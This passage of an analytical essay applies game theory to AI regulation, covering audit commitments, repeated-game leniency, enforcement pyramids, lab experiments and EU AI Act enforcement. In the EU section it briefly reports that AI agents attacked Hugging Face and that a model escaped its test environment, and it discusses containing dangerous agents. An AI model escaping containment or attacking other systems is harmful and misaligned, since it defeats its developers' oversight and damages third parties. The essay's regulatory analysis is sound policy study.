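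*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) helps explain the difference. It proves that in two-player games without certain coincidental ties, if a leader's best commitment is a pure policy, that policy and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Such a commitment can select a good equilibrium where one exists, as in Game 1, but it can't create one.

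### Announcing an audit rate

The regulator gains most from commitment in Game 4. With the starting payoffs, the lab is indifferent between complying and not complying at an audit rate of 20%, and it complies at any higher rate.

If the regulator commits to auditing 21% of the time, the lab always complies. The regulator then loses 0.21 from audits and nothing from violations, compared with a loss of 1 in the simultaneous equilibrium. The lab gets 0 in both cases, so the commitment helps the regulator without making the lab worse off.

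The regulator audits barely more than before. In the simultaneous equilibrium, the lab had to violate 10% of the time, because otherwise the regulator would have had no reason to audit. But a regulator that has committed to auditing will do so even if the lab never violates.

Heavier penalties help again when the regulator commits first. Raising the penalty f from 8 to 18 lowers the audit rate needed for deterrence from 20% to 10%, and the regulator's loss falls to about 0.1. Tsebelis's objection doesn't apply, because a committed regulator can't respond to better behaviour by auditing less.

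*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the auditor commit to a level of punishment as well as to audit rates. Its main example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records improperly. In the model, punishment reduces the auditor's payoff, because heavy fines can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. If each unit of penalty in Game 4 added 0.01 to the regulator's loss, its total loss would be 0.28 with a penalty of either 8 or 18. The best penalty would be about 12, with a loss of 0.26.

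Blocki and colleagues also argue that auditors should publish their policies. They compare this to the computer security principle that a system should remain secure even if attackers know how it works. Publication also simplifies the follower's decision. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a follower that sees the leader's policy doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs, whereas in a simultaneous game it would have to work out what the leader wants. A lab that knows the audit rate doesn't need to guess how much the regulator minds a missed violation, though the regulator still has to estimate the lab's payoffs.

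A regulator can commit to a policy without publishing every detail of it. It can announce how often it will test models for dangerous capabilities and keep the test questions secret, so that labs can't train their models to pass.

### Why the lab might not believe the announcement

Once the lab complies, the regulator would like to stop auditing, and a lab that expects it to stop will start breaking the rules again. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out.

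The lab may also find it hard to check whether the regulator is auditing at the rate it committed to, because the lab sees only the audits and not the probability behind them. If the regulator decides once a quarter whether to audit, a lab facing a 21% rate has a 39% chance of going a whole year without an audit. A year without one is therefore weak evidence that the regulator has cut the rate. Korzhyk and colleagues raise a related concern about security forces, whose opponents may not find it worthwhile to study their patrols. They suggest that the simultaneous game may then be the better model.

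A legislature can make an announcement more credible by turning it into a statutory duty. If a court or minister can penalize the regulator by more than 1 for each audit it skips, the regulator will keep auditing even a lab it believes is complying. Illinois goes further by placing the duty on the lab, which must hire the auditor itself.

A fixed budget that the regulator can spend only on audits removes its incentive to cancel them, because cancelling an audit doesn't free up money for anything else. But the legislature can cut the next year's budget, and it will be most inclined to do so in years without violations. A regulator that deals with many labs over many years may also keep its word to protect its reputation.

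### When the follower responds badly

At an audit rate of exactly 20%, the lab in Game 4 is indifferent between complying and violating. The regulator loses 0.2 from auditing whichever the lab chooses. If the lab violates, the regulator also loses an average of 8 from undetected violations, for a total of 8.2.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, showed that mixed commitments are typically fragile in this way. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 there is only one optimal commitment, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

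Game 4 shows why. As long as the lab complies, each percentage point the regulator cuts from the audit rate saves the same amount of money. The regulator therefore keeps cutting until the lab would stop complying if the rate fell any further. At that rate, the lab is indifferent between complying and not complying. The only other possible stopping point is a pure policy, such as Flexible in Game 1.

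The gap between the good and bad responses is also rarely small. When the leader's payoffs can lie anywhere between −W and W, the probability of a mixed optimum with a gap of Δ or less is at most roughly proportional to Δ/W. The theorem does not show how often the gap is very large, since many games have a pure optimum and no gap.

Bulinski and colleagues advise leaders with an unstable optimum to consider other mixtures. Moving slightly away from the edge is enough if the follower always chooses its best response, but not if it makes small mistakes or if the leader has misjudged its payoffs. Suppose the lab's gain from a violation is 2.5 instead of 2. Deterrence then requires an audit rate of 23.8%, so the lab violates at the announced rate of 21%, and the regulator loses about 8.1. A regulator that can't know the lab's payoffs exactly could protect itself by auditing at 30% instead of 21%,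 which would deter violations with gains of up to 3.4 and add only 0.09 to its auditing costs.

A leader can plan for the worst response instead of assuming that ties will break in its favour. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves and commits to auditing each kind of report at a certain rate. Applicants then respond in whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. In the basic version, one applicant's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do, so the worst equilibrium is the one in which every indifferent applicant breaks the tie against the agency.

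In one example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the agency audits claims for 2 with probability p, an applicant entitled to 1 expects 2 − 4p from lying, and so does better by lying when p is below 25%. Above 25% everyone tells the truth, and the agency's average payoff rises towards 1.875 as the audit rate falls towards 25%. At exactly 25%, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and if they all lie, the agency's payoff drops to 0.25.

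The agency therefore has no best policy, because whatever rate above 25% it chooses, a lower one would do slightly better. Das and colleagues prove that it can still get as close to the ideal payoff as it likes, and give a fast algorithm for doing so. They also prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the agency, as in the committed version of Game 4.

Another of their results may not carry over to AI labs. They find that the agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the overall pattern of reports, but this result holds only if each applicant is too small to affect the pattern. Only a handful of labs develop frontier models, so the regulator will notice if one of them changes what it reports.

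### The lab as leader

A lab can also commit first. The table gives the payoffs for each order of play, with the lab's payoff listed first, assuming that a follower with equally good options chooses the one the leader prefers.

| | Simultaneous choice | Regulator leads | Lab leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 4, 4 or 2, 2 (or 2.67, 2 if mixed) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Game 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4.5, 2 |
| Game 4 | 0, −1 | 0, −0.2 | 0.2, −1 |

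Game 2 changes most when the lab leads. If the lab binds itself to Open, the regulator responds with Flexible and both get 4. The regulator had avoided leniency because the lab could exploit it, and the lab's commitment removes that option. To bind itself, the lab would have to do something it couldn't easily undo, such as giving the regulator's staff permanent access to its test results, rather than just make a promise.

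The lab can get slightly more by committing to Open only half the time. The regulator is then indifferent, and if it chooses Flexible, the lab gets 4.5. But if it chooses Strict, the lab gets only 1, so this is another unstable optimum. The regulator gets 2 either way, no more than in the simultaneous game. Committing fully to Open gives the lab 0.5 less than the best case of 4.5, but it gives the regulator a clear reason to choose Flexible.

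Committing first also helps the lab in Game 4, though the result is less attractive. A lab that could commit to breaking the rule slightly less than 10% of the time would not be worth auditing, and it would get almost 0.2 instead of 0. A lab is unlikely to announce such a policy, but it could approach it by keeping its violations just rare enough that nobody investigates.

Firms in other industries have restrained themselves to head off regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a game in which consumers must pay to organise a political campaign. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and the campaign for it would cost them 4. If the industry voluntarily makes changes worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. Consumers end up slightly better off than if they had campaigned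 and won, and the industry does less than the law would have required.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in conservation group membership, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat increased. This supports the theory, although a growing environmental movement could also affect firms through their customers and employees. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* adds that, once the costs of influencing policy are included, self-regulation benefits everyone only under certain conditions.

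The White House accord could serve the same purpose for AI labs, but it is doubtful that it amounts to a commitment. A chemical company that has installed cleaner equipment has already paid for it and has little reason to take it out. A lab can revise a voluntary safety policy much more easily, and it will be most tempted to do so after the campaign for a law has lost momentum, when the public would have to start organising again. Lawmakers considering self-regulation for an industry should therefore ask how easily it could go back on its promises.

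### Releasing a model that nobody uses

Others can exploit a regulator that always responds to the latest developments. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied a market in which two traders each choose an AI model to bargain for them, and a regulator sets the rules to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible.

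Shapira and colleagues give an example of what they call a "poisoned apple". Four models are available at first. Under the fairest rules, Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and the fairness score would drop to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that keep it at 0.990. Under the new rules, neither trader uses the fifth model, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

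They looked for the effect in GLEE, a collection of about 80,000 simulated games in which 13 language models bargained, negotiated or tried to persuade each other. They compared outcomes before and after more than 50,000 hypothetical releases. Many releases helped one trader and hurt the other, and in some settings up to about three in ten of these cases were poisoned apples. After 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best.

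Letting the regulator ban one model raised the rate of poisoned apples from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion games where it wanted efficiency. A new release could then change both the rules and which model the regulator banned. The rate eventually fell as the regulator could ban more models.

A regulator that had committed to the original rules could not have fallen for the trick in the example. But Alice would then have used the new model, and the fairness score would have been 0.976 instead of 0.990. Commitment protects a regulator from manipulation but makes it slower to adapt, which is a real drawback in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

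The simulations don't show that any developer has released a model for this purpose. Shapira and colleagues did not model the decision to release, and their players are traders who use AI models, not labs negotiating over safety. Their simulated regulator also knows the exact outcome of every set of rules, which no real regulator does.

### The EU AI Act as a commitment

The EU announced the AI Act's duties and penalties well in advance. Duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The maximum fine for these companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The enforcement powers took effect on schedule, which is some evidence that the EU keeps to its announced policies.

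Other parts of the act were delayed. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the August 2026 start of duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. National governments were also late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for market surveillance, which were due in August 2025.

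A company that spent heavily to meet the original deadline has learned that waiting might have been cheaper. Christoph notes that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, so a frontier lab shouldn't infer too much from it. Still, the delay shows that a statute is binding only while the legislature is willing to leave it unchanged.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and this ban did start on time, on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that on the same day the Commission used its powers under a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

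In Game 4's terms, the act commits the EU to a maximum penalty but not to an audit rate, because no provision requires the AI Office to check each lab a certain number of times. Suppose a lab has a turnover of €20 billion and could gain €20 million from a violation. If it expected the maximum fine of €600 million, a 3.2% chance of an audit would deter it. If it expected a tenth of that fine, the chance would have to be 25%.

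An office with few staff may struggle to reach the higher figure. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can make up for part of the shortage by getting others to watch the labs. It has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on general-purpose models, and for whistleblowers, which raise the chance that it will learn of a violation without an audit.

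The office's early conduct sent mixed signals. OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the new powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. A trade association for small technology firms criticised the EU's silence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A Commission official said the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

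The first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August, included extra questions that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer about their additional duties, Mätzler reports. The office's October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

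It is unclear whether the act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its reach, and that some argue it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts reject the official's reading, the act imposes no penalty for such an escape, however often the office investigates.

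By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, though Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so that month or in January. The sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the act exempts some research activities.

Formal proceedings could also worsen relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Game 4 counts only the price of an audit as the cost of enforcement, but enforcement by the Commission may also lead to a trade dispute. The Commission will face this risk each time it considers fining an American lab, unlike the legislators who set the maximum fine.

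## Repeated dealings and conditional leniency

The Commission and the labs will deal with each other for years, so each can base its next decision on the other's last one. This could change the outcome of Game 2. If they play that game only once, the lab exploits any leniency, even if the regulator has committed to its policy in advance. A regulator that expects to meet the lab again can offer leniency that lasts only as long as the lab stays open.

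### Repeating Game 2

This plan fails if both sides know which round is the last. Suppose it is the tenth. The lab has no future leniency to protect in that round, so it plays Minimal and the regulator plays Strict. Both sides know this in the ninth round, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Suppose instead that there is always some chance of another round. A player's discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It reflects both the player's impatience and the chance that the next round will happen. If a lab values next year's money at 90% of this year's and sees an 80% chance that the present arrangement will last until then, its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

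Now let the lab play Open and the regulator Flexible until one of them does something else, after which both play Minimal/Strict for ever. A lab that stays open gets 4 in every round, which is worth 4/(1 − δ) today. A lab that switches to Minimal gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Staying open is at least as good if

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

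The regulator doesn't need any patience, because playing Strict against an open lab would give it 2 instead of 4 in that same round.

Slow detection makes the condition much harder to meet. If the regulator takes four rounds to discover a breach, the lab earns a payoff of 5 in each of those rounds before the punishment starts. Staying open is then worthwhile only if δ⁴ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.76.

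The threat of punishment is credible because Minimal/Strict is an equilibrium of the single-round game, so once the punishment has begun, neither side can gain by being the only one to abandon it. In Game 4, by contrast, a regulator that had announced an audit rate wanted to drop it as soon as the lab complied.

However, both sides could gain by agreeing to start again, since each would get 4 instead of 2. A lab that expects the regulator to forgive it at once expects to lose little by breaching. A short punishment reduces this problem because the two sides gain less by ending it early. If both sides play Minimal/Strict for one round and then return to Open/Flexible, a lab that breaches gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, which is enough to deter any lab with a discount factor of at least 1/2.

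### Many equilibria again

According to the folk theorem, when two sufficiently patient players repeat a game, any pair of average payoffs they could reach by some pattern of play can be an equilibrium outcome, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published it.

In Game 2, each side can limit the other to a payoff of 2. The theorem therefore covers every pair of average payoffs that mixing the four cells can produce, as long as both are above 2. The regulator's average could be as high as 4, and the lab's could be almost 4.5.

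For example, the two sides might repeat a three-round cycle, playing Open/Flexible for two rounds and Minimal/Flexible in the third. The lab would average 4.33 and the regulator 2.67. The regulator would accept the third round because objecting would lead to Minimal/Strict permanently. This works if the regulator's discount factor is at least about 0.62. Playing Minimal/Strict in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the two sides are.

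Repetition makes cooperation possible in Game 2, but it also brings back the problem of Game 1, in which each side had to guess which equilibrium the other expected. Suppose each side chooses once between two policies for the whole relationship. It can cooperate until the other side stops cooperating, or it can be guarded from the start. With a discount factor of 0.8, the discounted average payoffs per round are as follows.

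| Game 2 repeated | Regulator: conditionally Flexible | Regulator: always Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Lab: conditionally Open | 4, 4 | 1.6, 2 |
| Lab: always Minimal | 2.6, 1.6 | 2, 2 |

Like Game 1, this game has a cooperative equilibrium and a guarded one. But cooperating is now much less risky, because a player that guesses wrong loses for only one round. The lab should cooperate if it is at least 22% sure that the regulator will, compared with 67% in Game 1. The regulator needs to be only 17% sure that the lab will cooperate, compared with 50% in Game 1.

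Cooperation is also risk-dominant here, because the product of the losses from leaving it is 2.8, compared with 0.16 for the guarded equilibrium. If the players are less patient, with δ between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation can last once it has started, but the guarded policy is the safer choice. A focal point such as the EU's Code of Practice is most useful in that range, since neither side can rely on the other to risk cooperating unprompted.

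### Scholz's model of enforcement

The political scientist John Scholz applied repeated games to enforcement in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), which starts from two disputes over hydrocarbon pollution in California. In one district, a firm changed its production methods with the agency's tacit consent and cut emissions further than the legally required scrubber would have, at a much lower cost. In another, a firm fought the agency over a similar rule, then installed the smallest scrubber it legally could and ran it badly.

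Scholz roughly estimated the numbers for these two outcomes and made up the numbers for the other two. The table gives the firm's annual cost and the resulting cut in pollution.

| | Agency: cooperative | Agency: strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm: complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm: evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

This is a full prisoner's dilemma because both the firm and the agency are tempted to defect. If the firm pays for its own solution and the agency still insists on the scrubber, the agency gets both. Labs similarly worry that if they are open, the regulator will be strict anyway (Open/Strict). Game 2 assumes the regulator has no such temptation, which may be too favorable to regulators.

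Scholz recommends that the agency play tit-for-tat, a strategy that did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. The agency cooperates in the first round and then matches the firm's behavior in the previous round. Scholz describes this strategy as "at once vengeful and forgiving". A firm that evades saves $1 million that year, but if it returns to complying the next year, it faces strict enforcement and pays $2 million more than usual. Complying throughout is therefore worthwhile if the firm's discount factor is above 0.5. Financial experts at the time put the cost of capital for an average industrial company at around 20%, which Scholz converted into a discount factor of 0.8.

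Cooperation in this model depends on three conditions. The agency must punish evasion promptly and stop once the firm complies. Firms must care enough about future encounters to give up a short-term gain. The available sanctions and savings must also make cooperation worth more to the firm than continued evasion and punishment.

In a second example from the paper, the discount factor a firm needs to cooperate depends heavily on the payoffs. The threshold starts at 0.67, but drops to 0.23 if the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that cut their costs by 10%. Lighter penalties for firms that make an effort, and for firms under cooperative enforcement, have about the same effect. Raising every penalty by the same amount doesn't change the threshold, because it doesn't change what the firm gains by cooperating.

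If the agency instead gets better at monitoring only cooperative firms, and this raises their costs of $9,400 by just $150, the discount factor required for cooperation rises to 0.92. This is because freedom from close supervision was part of the reward for cooperating. An AI regulator could lose cooperation in the same way if it uses each disclosure to demand more from the lab that made it.

Punishing a few firms can also lead many others to comply. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who helped run price controls in the United States during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule, about 5% would never obey, and the other 75% would obey if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. These figures were his impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the model's account of why most firms might comply without much sense of duty.

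### Persuasion before punishment

Tit-for-tat gives the regulator only two settings, cooperative and strict. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes a range of responses called an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion and moves up only if the firm keeps refusing to cooperate. Braithwaite's earlier paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, gives an example in which persuasion is followed by a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally loss of the licence.

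The intermediate steps make threats believable. Braithwaite points out that many agencies can do nothing serious to a firm except withdraw its licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that the agency can hardly ever do it, so firms don't take the threat seriously. In Game 2, suppose the lab would lose 20 if its model were recalled, but the regulator would order a recall after only 2% of breaches. The lab's expected loss from a breach is then 0.4, less than the 1 it gains. If the regulator instead imposed a fine of 2 after 80% of breaches, the expected loss would be 1.6, which is enough to deter the lab.

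According to this theory, the drastic sanctions are still useful because they discourage firms from letting a dispute escalate. Braithwaite had helped to classify 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group, which he called "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers and almost never used them. It included the central bank, which could take over other banks, and the broadcasting tribunal. But he acknowledged that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. A regulator may never use its powers because firms fear them and comply, or because it has given in to the industry.

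Scholz assumes that firms care only about costs. Ayres and Braithwaite reach a similar strategy from the view that most companies obey most laws because they are laws, and that heavy punishment destroys goodwill. Braithwaite also thought that regulators had to rely on persuasion in industries where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI.

The EU's AI Office has a fairly complete pyramid, from informal talks up to the withdrawal of a model, while AISI has only the lower steps. But having the powers isn't enough. Regulators elsewhere have found gradual escalation hard to carry out, and *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) argued that a regulator must respond to how a firm operates and thinks as well as to its attitude. A willing lab may break a rule because its engineers don't understand their own model, and a fine would not give them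 that understanding.

Leniency towards firms that report their own violations is a common form of cooperative enforcement. Potoski and Prakash (2004), in *The Regulation Dilemma*, studied it in environmental regulation, where governments offered relief to firms that policed themselves and promptly disclosed what they found. They concluded that leniency benefits both sides, but only when both cooperate. If firms are likely to evade the rules, the government does better with deterrence. In a 2002 working paper, they also wrote that rigid enforcement may give firms strong reasons to evade the law or stay out of voluntary codes.

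These conclusions match the cells of Game 2, but the advice about deterrence is weaker when the game is repeated. In the example above, a regulator that can withdraw its leniency after one round needs to be only 17% sure that the lab won't abuse it. The regulator could therefore reasonably try leniency on a lab that will probably abuse it, as long as one round of abuse does limited damage. Potoski and Prakash also say that cooperation requires credible signals from both sides, so a lab needs a way to prove its good intentions.

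### Harrington's two groups

A regulator can also respond to a violation by inspecting the firm more often. Winston Harrington proposed a model of this kind in 1988 to explain a puzzle that *Regulatory Dealing* describes. Firms often complied even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued violators and its expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance.

In Harrington's scheme, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It seldom inspects the lenient group and fines it lightly, and it often inspects the strict group and fines it heavily. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has some chance of moving back, which gives it a reason to comply beyond avoiding a fine.

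Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan tested the scheme in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. Participants in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The average fine for violating in the strict group was therefore 150 a round. In one version, complying cost 200, so a participant who considered only the current round would violate.

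But if inspectors returned 90% of the people they found complying to the lenient group, complying gave a 45% chance of escape in each round. With a discount factor of 0.9, that chance was worth about 112, which lowered the net cost of complying to 88, less than 150. If inspectors returned only 10%, the chance was worth about 23, and violating was the better choice. Harrington calls this extra incentive leverage.

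The 114 participants were students at Purdue University. Each made 61 choices over seven sequences of rounds with different costs and chances of return. Each sequence had a 90% chance of continuing after every round, which produced the discount factor of 0.9. Median earnings were $12.75. In one sequence, compliance cost only 7 and most people complied. The table gives the results for the other six.

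| Cost of complying | Chance of return after passing an inspection | Violations, lenient group | Violations, strict group | Prediction, strict group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 73% | 22% | 0% |
| 100 | 90% | 83% | 18% | 0% |
| 200 | 10% | 86% | 49% | 100% |
| 200 | 90% | 89% | 37% | 0% |
| 375 | 10% | 90% | 81% | 100% |
| 375 | 90% | 93% | 64% | 100% |

The model also predicts that everyone in the lenient group will violate in all six cases, and most people did. In the strict group, people responded to the incentives in the predicted direction, but much less sharply than predicted. A better chance of returning to the lenient group significantly reduced violations at all three compliance costs, although the model predicts an effect only when complying costs 200. Cason and Gangadharan explain the pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost them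 more. They found no sign that dislike of risk was responsible.

When complying cost 200, people violated the rules in 70% of all their choices if return to the lenient group was easy and in 58% if it was hard. Easy return improved behaviour in the strict group, but it also put more people back in the lenient group, where nearly everyone broke the rules. A regulator with weak penalties and few inspectors might accept this to get some compliance from firms that would otherwise never comply. The trade-off would be a poor one if violations by firms in good standing could be dangerous.

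The experiment tested only half of the relationship, because the inspectors were a computer program with fixed probabilities. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Neither assumption holds for AI labs. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation of the original puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some areas to get more compliance in others.

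Still, inspecting past violators more often could be useful where the law limits fines, as in Illinois. The state's AI act sets a higher maximum fine for later violations but requires the same annual audit whatever a company's record. Varying audits by record could help in ways that a simple deterrence model misses. Dari‐Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2024) showed in *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* that when regulators reward good records and firms are free to leave the regulated activity, the largest possible penalty may not be the best one, and more frequent audits can even lower the cost of enforcement.

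### Evidence from real inspections

Some agencies seem to behave roughly as Harrington described. Cason and Gangadharan cite Eric Helland's finding that regulators inspected an American pulp and paper mill more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation there. Heather Eckert studied Canadian petroleum storage sites and found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

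The most direct evidence on cooperation comes from workplace safety. *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (Scholz, 1991) compared how American states enforced Occupational Safety and Health Administration rules, and found that enforcement reduced injury rates more where it was cooperative. This is better evidence than a laboratory game because it measures actual injuries. But states that choose cooperative enforcement may differ in other ways, such as having employers who are easier to work with.

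Scholz also found that the groups the policy was supposed to benefit opposed and sabotaged cooperation. To outsiders, an inspector who overlooks a minor violation to get a more important improvement looks much like one who is too friendly with the firm. People worried about AI may react the same way when a regulator is lenient with a lab, even if the lab gave something valuable in return.

### Why AI is a hard case

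Scholz thought cooperation was easier where inspectors and firms met often, and compared the federal workplace safety agency, which had 1,515 sites for each inspector, with a Californian dairy division, which had 63. Frontier AI has an advantage over most industries here, because there are so few frontier labs that even a regulator with a small staff can get to know each of them.

But a lab may make few decisions as important as a major release, and the temptation to cheat varies greatly from one to the next. Let g be what the lab gets from exploiting a lenient regulator, which is 5 in Game 2. With permanent punishment, the lab stays open only if δ ≥ (g − 4)/(g − 2). If g rises to 10 for a single release, the lab needs a discount factor of at least 0.75, and if g rises to 22, the lab needs at least 0.9. A lab that thought one model would decide the whole market might cheat after years of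 good behaviour, so its record would be a poor guide to what it would do when the stakes were highest.

Rapid change makes records less informative in another way, because a lab that ran careful tests on chatbots may not know how to test agents that can break into other companies' computers. Change can also end the arrangement. Suppose a breach takes a year to discover and a round lasts three months. A lab with an ordinary cost of capital has a discount factor of about 0.95 per quarter, well above the 0.76 it needs. If it also thinks there is a one-in-four chance each quarter that new technology or new laws will end the arrangement, its discount factor drops to 0.71 and it does better by cheating.

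Elections create a similar problem on a known date. The American administration that negotiated the White House accord will leave office in January 2029. If the labs were sure that its successor would ignore their records, the reasoning about a known last round would apply, and cooperation could break down well before then. A statute or a permanent agency helps because it may outlast a government, though legislatures also change their minds, as the delays to the EU's AI Act show. Scholz notes that cooperation can suffer as soon as firms anticipate an unfavourable change. Politics can also make the regulator unwilling to punish. In Scholz's pollution example, if leniency brought the agency political support worth more than 25 tons of pollution, it would always be lenient and the firm would always evade.

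Detection is likely to be slow and unreliable. If a regulator has only a 25% chance of noticing a continuing breach in any round, permanent punishment works only on labs with a discount factor of at least 0.67. If the chance is 10%, the minimum rises to 0.83. Scholz points out that delay also weakens the threat of punishment. If an agency needs two years instead of one to be sure what a firm has done, a discount factor of 0.8 becomes 0.64. Labs' own reports can speed up detection if the labs disclose incidents promptly.

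Regulators will also accuse some careful labs by mistake, because it is often unclear whether a model's bad behaviour shows that its developer broke a rule. Suppose this happens to an open lab in 5% of rounds and δ is 0.8. Under permanent punishment, the lab's average payoff falls from 4 to 3.67. If the punishment lasts one round, the average is 3.92, and the lab still has enough reason to stay open. Cason and Gangadharan mention a more extreme version, in which the regulator puts habitual offenders in a third group that no firm can leave. This reduces violations sharply if inspectors never make mistakes, but if they do, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

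Leniency is much harder to defend when a single violation could be catastrophic. A regulator playing tit-for-tat can be exploited for one round before it responds, and in Game 2 its payoff in that round is 0. Suppose the payoff is instead −100 because the lab's unreported flaw leads to a disaster. With a discount factor of 0.8, the regulator should then try conditional leniency only if it is at least 91% sure that the lab will cooperate, up from 17%. The threat of losing future leniency may also deter the lab less, because that loss wouldn't matter if the disaster had already bankrupted it.

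A regulator can make its leniency depend on the risk. If a lab files a training-data summary late or is slow to report a minor fault, the regulator can be lenient and see whether the lab improves. But it can't safely wait to find out whether a lab will keep a dangerous agent contained, so it has to check the containment before the agent runs, however good the lab's record is.

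## What the lab knows and the regulator does not

A lab usually knows better than its regulator whether it would abuse leniency. A careful lab is one with the payoffs of Game 1, where it does best to be open with a Flexible regulator, and a careless lab is one with the payoffs of Game 2, where it does best to exploit such a regulator. The regulator's payoffs are the same in both games, and it has to choose a policy without knowing which kind of lab it faces.

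John Harsanyi showed in the late 1960s how to treat this kind of uncertainty as part of a single game. The game starts with a random draw of the lab's type. The lab learns the result, but the regulator knows only the probabilities. Let r be the probability that the lab is careful.

### When leniency is worth the risk

The careless lab always plays Minimal, and the careful lab plays Open if it expects the regulator to be Flexible. The chance of meeting an open lab is therefore at most r, and Flexible gives the regulator an average payoff of at most 4r. As in Game 1, Flexible is worth choosing only if the chance of meeting an open lab is at least 1/2, so r must be at least 1/2.

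Suppose r is 0.4. The regulator would get at most 1.6 from playing Flexible, so it plays Strict. The careful lab expects this and plays Minimal, and everyone gets 2. The careful lab would have got 4 if the regulator had known its type. When r is above 1/2, cooperation with careful labs is possible but not guaranteed. If the regulator expects even careful labs to play Minimal, it still plays Strict, as in Game 1.

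Knowing the lab's type helps the regulator most when it thinks the two types are equally likely. If r is 0.5, a regulator that can tell the types apart averages 3 by being Flexible only with careful labs, compared with 2 if it can't. If r is 0.8, the same knowledge raises its average only from 3.2 to 3.6.

### What a credible signal has to cost

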